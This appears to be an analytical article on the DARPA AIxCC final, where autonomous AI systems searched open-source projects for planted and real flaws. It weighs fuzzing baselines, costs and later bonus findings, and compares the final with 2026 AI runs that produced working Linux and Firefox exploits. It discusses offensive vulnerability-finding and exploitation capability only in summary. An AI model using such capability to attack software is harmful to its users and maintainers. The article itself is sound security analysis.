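The systems ran autonomously during the scored round. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, silently failed on every challenge built on POI, a library for handling Office files, and nobody on the team could intervene. Other teams' systems found the four flaws in POI that the organizers had not planted.

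But people had done a lot of work before the final. The 24 projects came with 301 harnesses, which determined what code the systems could test. Five teams started their fuzzers with inputs they had collected from public databases. All seven teams had three unscored rounds to find and fix problems with their systems. After the final, people decided which crashes mattered.

Some of the findings were already known or fell outside a project's threat model. But even a few flaws that were new to the maintainers and worth fixing would be enough to show that an autonomous system can find them, and Woeste's list of six affected projects makes it likely that there were a few. It is harder to establish how much AI contributed to the findings.

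### How far plain fuzzing gets

Fuzzing is much older than language models, so Zhang and colleagues measured what it could find alone. They ran ordinary fuzzers on the harnesses that led to planted flaws, with 16 processor cores per harness, for up to six hours. They did this three times and counted a flaw if any run found it.

The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Zhang and colleagues say the Java results were worse because the programs tended to need more structured inputs, the starting inputs were poorer, and many of the planted flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

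The seven systems together found 54 flaws, including 22 that plain fuzzing missed (eight in C and 14 in Java). Plain fuzzing found 34, so the systems must have missed two of those.

This baseline favors fuzzing in one way, because the researchers knew which harnesses to run, while the competing systems had to spread their effort over all the harnesses in a project, with up to eight challenges open at once. But the fuzzing ran for only six hours, while the systems had 12 hours for a full scan. The whole experiment used 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $450 at five cents each.

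Zhang and colleagues attribute the 22 extra flaws mainly to language models. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain mainly combined standard fuzzing with models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The types of flaws also suggest that models helped. A fuzzer makes progress by reaching new code. If a program first checks that its input matches a long text pattern, an input that is nearly right gets no further than one that is completely wrong. A model can read the pattern in the source code and write an input that matches. Several of the 22 flaws were behind similar obstacles, such as compressed data or unusual text encodings.

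This is good evidence, but it's indirect. Zhang and colleagues didn't do the most direct test, which would be to switch off the models in one of the systems and run it again on the same challenges.

They also conclude that the final mostly rewarded broad coverage rather than solving hard problems. They think a system with only plain fuzzing and a basic language-model patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had kept working throughout.

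### Did models find the real flaws?

Zhang and colleagues report no fuzzing baseline for the 25 real findings, and their experiment can't supply one. Each run stopped once it had found all the planted flaws that a harness could reach. They also ran only harnesses with a planted flaw, which excluded HertzBeat and healthcare-data-harmonization, each of which had one real finding and no planted flaws. An adequate baseline would take fairly little compute. Someone with the organisers' copies could run plain fuzzing on every harness for 12 hours and count how many of the 25 it finds.

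Without that, there are only clues, and they point in different directions.

The models' advantage was clearest in delta scans, where they could focus their search on a code change. Of the 22 planted flaws that only the competing systems found, 15 were in delta scans. But 19 of the 25 real findings came from full scans, where the systems had no code change to guide them. Four of the 25 are signed integer overflows, and spotting these depends partly on whether a team has turned on the right sanitizer. Several teams used that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits' system correctly handled the overflow that the organisers had planted in dav1d, a video decoder.

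BugBuster's results also suggest that a system could score well on PoVs with little help from models. It spent only $1,100 on them and used them mainly to write starting inputs for its fuzzers. Yet it earned 70.1 points for PoVs, second only to Atlantis with 79.6, partly because it stayed online while Buttercup and RoboDuck were failing. Total scores did rise with spending on models, but patches earned more points than PoVs, and every team used models to write patches.

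FuzzingBrain, however, is the best evidence that models found some of the real flaws. Most of its PoVs came from direct model reasoning, and it found six real flaws, including two that no other team found. Unless those six were very different from the rest of its output, models probably found at least some of them. AI also wrote more than 90% of FuzzingBrain's code, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the system still beat three other finalists.

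It is unclear whether Lacrosse, which broke down early and spent $600 on models, found a real flaw. Zhang and colleagues state that all seven teams did, but they also credit Lacrosse with only one correct PoV after removing duplicates, and that one was for a planted flaw. These statements conflict unless their tally of PoVs leaves out some real findings.

Woeste thinks the harnesses that the teams shared probably led some projects to the same bugs. If so, ordinary fuzzing was enough to find these bugs once a suitable harness existed, and language models weren't essential.

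The models may still have helped find those flaws, since a project can run a harness for weeks and the systems had only hours. Woeste doesn't say how many flaws this explanation covers or who wrote the harnesses. But the explanation weakens the argument that AI succeeded where years of fuzzing had failed, because in some cases the fuzzing may have lacked only the right harness.

### Easy to see, hard to trigger

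Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought the flaws planted in curl were "rather straight forward" and suspected that many modern tools could find them. His daniel.haxx.se post describes three that are nearly the same. In each, the organisers added an invented network protocol to curl, with code that dereferences a null pointer. He suggested that future competitions would need harder flaws, but added that he had hardly looked at the other projects.

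The results only partly bear this out. Zhang and colleagues list three null-pointer flaws among those planted in curl, evidently the same three, and both plain fuzzing and all seven systems failed on two of them. To reach the faulty line, an input had to pass through a series of transformations, which used bit-level scrambling for one flaw and AES encryption with a text encoding on top for the other. Language models tended to make a mistake in one of the steps. A person reading the code can see the bad pointer at once, and a tool that only lists suspicious lines might flag it too, but the final required an input that made the program crash.

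The difficulty of the planted flaws is weak evidence of how difficult the real ones were to find. Nobody designed the real flaws, and the people who wrote and reviewed the code had missed all of them. But a flaw can also survive for years because nobody cared enough to look for it, which may be true of a crash on a deeply nested PDF.

Michael Brown of Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI has been particularly useful for "logic bugs", where the code does what it was written to do but the design is wrong. The real findings don't support this claim, because none of the 25 is clearly a logic bug. Several planted Java flaws come closer, such as those that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder, and the systems found some of these. The best evidence for what models add therefore comes from planted flaws, even though the real ones matter more to software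 users.

The systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, but this doesn't show that AI can find the same share of flaws in real software. Most of the 54 vulnerabilities the teams found were new only because the organisers had just written them, and these never threatened anyone.

### Cost per finding

The seven teams spent $355,500 during the round, or about $14,200 for each of the 25 real-world vulnerabilities they found. The actual cost per vulnerability was lower because the money also paid for finding 54 planted flaws and writing patches. Dividing the total evenly among all 79 flaws gives $4,500 each.

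These figures leave out the cost of building the systems. Adding the $14 million DARPA gave the finalists for development brings the cost of each real finding to about $574,000. But the systems can be reused, so this figure reflects the cost of the research more than the cost of finding the next flaw.

DARPA's best-known cost figure, $152, is much lower, but it is an average per task, not per flaw. Seven teams each worked on 48 scored challenges, making 336 attempts at an average cost of $1,060. DARPA must therefore have defined a task as something smaller than one team's work on one challenge, or left out some of the spending.

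Only $78,800 of the total, or 22%, went on language models. The rest paid for cloud computing, much of it for fuzzing.

Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits argues that the finalists' open-source tools are a cheaper alternative to the big AI companies' products. He told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude without realising it and get "very low-information bugs". This may be true of a careless user, but the finalists' systems depended on the same companies, with about 94% of their spending on models going to Anthropic and OpenAI. People who download the open-source systems for free still have to pay for the models.

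### Results outside the competition

All the scored challenges used C or Java projects with ready-to-run harnesses, so the final couldn't show how well the systems would do elsewhere. DARPA's bonus programme after the final is a better test. The finalists proposed important projects to examine, and DARPA tracked their work with the maintainers. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total.

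By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA paid $830,000 of the available $1.4 million, exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. This is odd because the scheme had a limit per project. The limit may have applied to each team separately, and several teams may often have worked on the same project.

Woeste gives figures for three of the teams, and these counts may overlap with the 83. FuzzingBrain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these, and 36 had fixes upstream. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects using OSS-CRS, with nine fixed and another eight confirmed. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in or around the Linux kernel and ten in other software.

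Maintainers agreed that something was wrong in about two-thirds of the findings from FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta. The final has no comparable figure, so these results are more convincing than the final's in this important respect.

These findings are weaker evidence about autonomy, because the teams chose their own targets, had months to work on them and could help their systems. The teams had also changed the systems to write reports for people instead of data for a scoring program, and newer models had come out. For medical devices, Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system, because their software usually comes only in compiled form, which is much harder for AI to read than source code. Hospitals were one reason for holding the competition, so this is a significant limit on what the final's results mean for them.

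Theori has since disclosed at least one flaw more serious than any known from the final. Copy Fail, which it disclosed on 29 April 2026, lets an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). Theori's AI system has found flaws in Linux, but the company's disclosure doesn't by itself show that the system found this one.

### The final beside a 2026 system

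By November 2026, the final's numbers looked small. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) describes a single run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in which an automated pipeline confirmed 948 flaws of the same general type as Copy Fail and wrote patches for them. Using the model cost $1.2 million.

The pipeline identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator-level access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). It also came up with at least ten new exploitation techniques. The cost per exploited flaw was roughly $1,280, according to Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026).

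| | AIxCC final, 2025 | OpenAI's run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 24 projects in C and Java | Linux kernel |
| Real flaws | 25 | 948 exploited, 1,724 identified |
| Proof | a crash through a harness | a working exploit that gives full control |
| Patches written | for 12 of the 25 | for all 948 |
| Spending | $355,500, including the search for planted flaws | $1.2 million |
| Cost per real flaw | at most $14,200 | about $1,280 |

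The strength of the proof matters more than the number of findings, because a working exploit shows that an attacker could use a flaw and a crash alone does not. No public account describes an exploit for any of the 25 findings from the final.

An attacker needs some access to a machine before exploiting one of the kernel flaws, whereas a malicious remote server might be able to exploit a buffer overflow in curl. One flaw of that kind could be worse than many of the 948, but nobody has shown that curl's overflow can be exploited this way.

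Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and models seem to have learned to find flaws before they learned to exploit them. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, the newer Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. Opus 4.6 was considerably newer than the models in the final, so the 25 crashes do not show that the 2025 systems could have attacked the software they searched.

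OpenAI's result raises some of the same questions as DARPA's. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If that share applies to the 948, about 630 remain, which is still 25 times the total from the final. The word "patched" in the headline is also ambiguous, since OpenAI's figure is for patches that its pipeline generated.

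The two results can't show exactly how much AI improved in between. OpenAI chose one very large target and spent more than three times as much on it as all seven finalists together spent on 24 projects. It used a model specialised for security work, and its pipeline had no 12-hour limit. The finalists' systems also spent time and money looking for planted flaws. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially in exploitation, where Anthropic's repeated experiment shows a large improvement from one model to the next.
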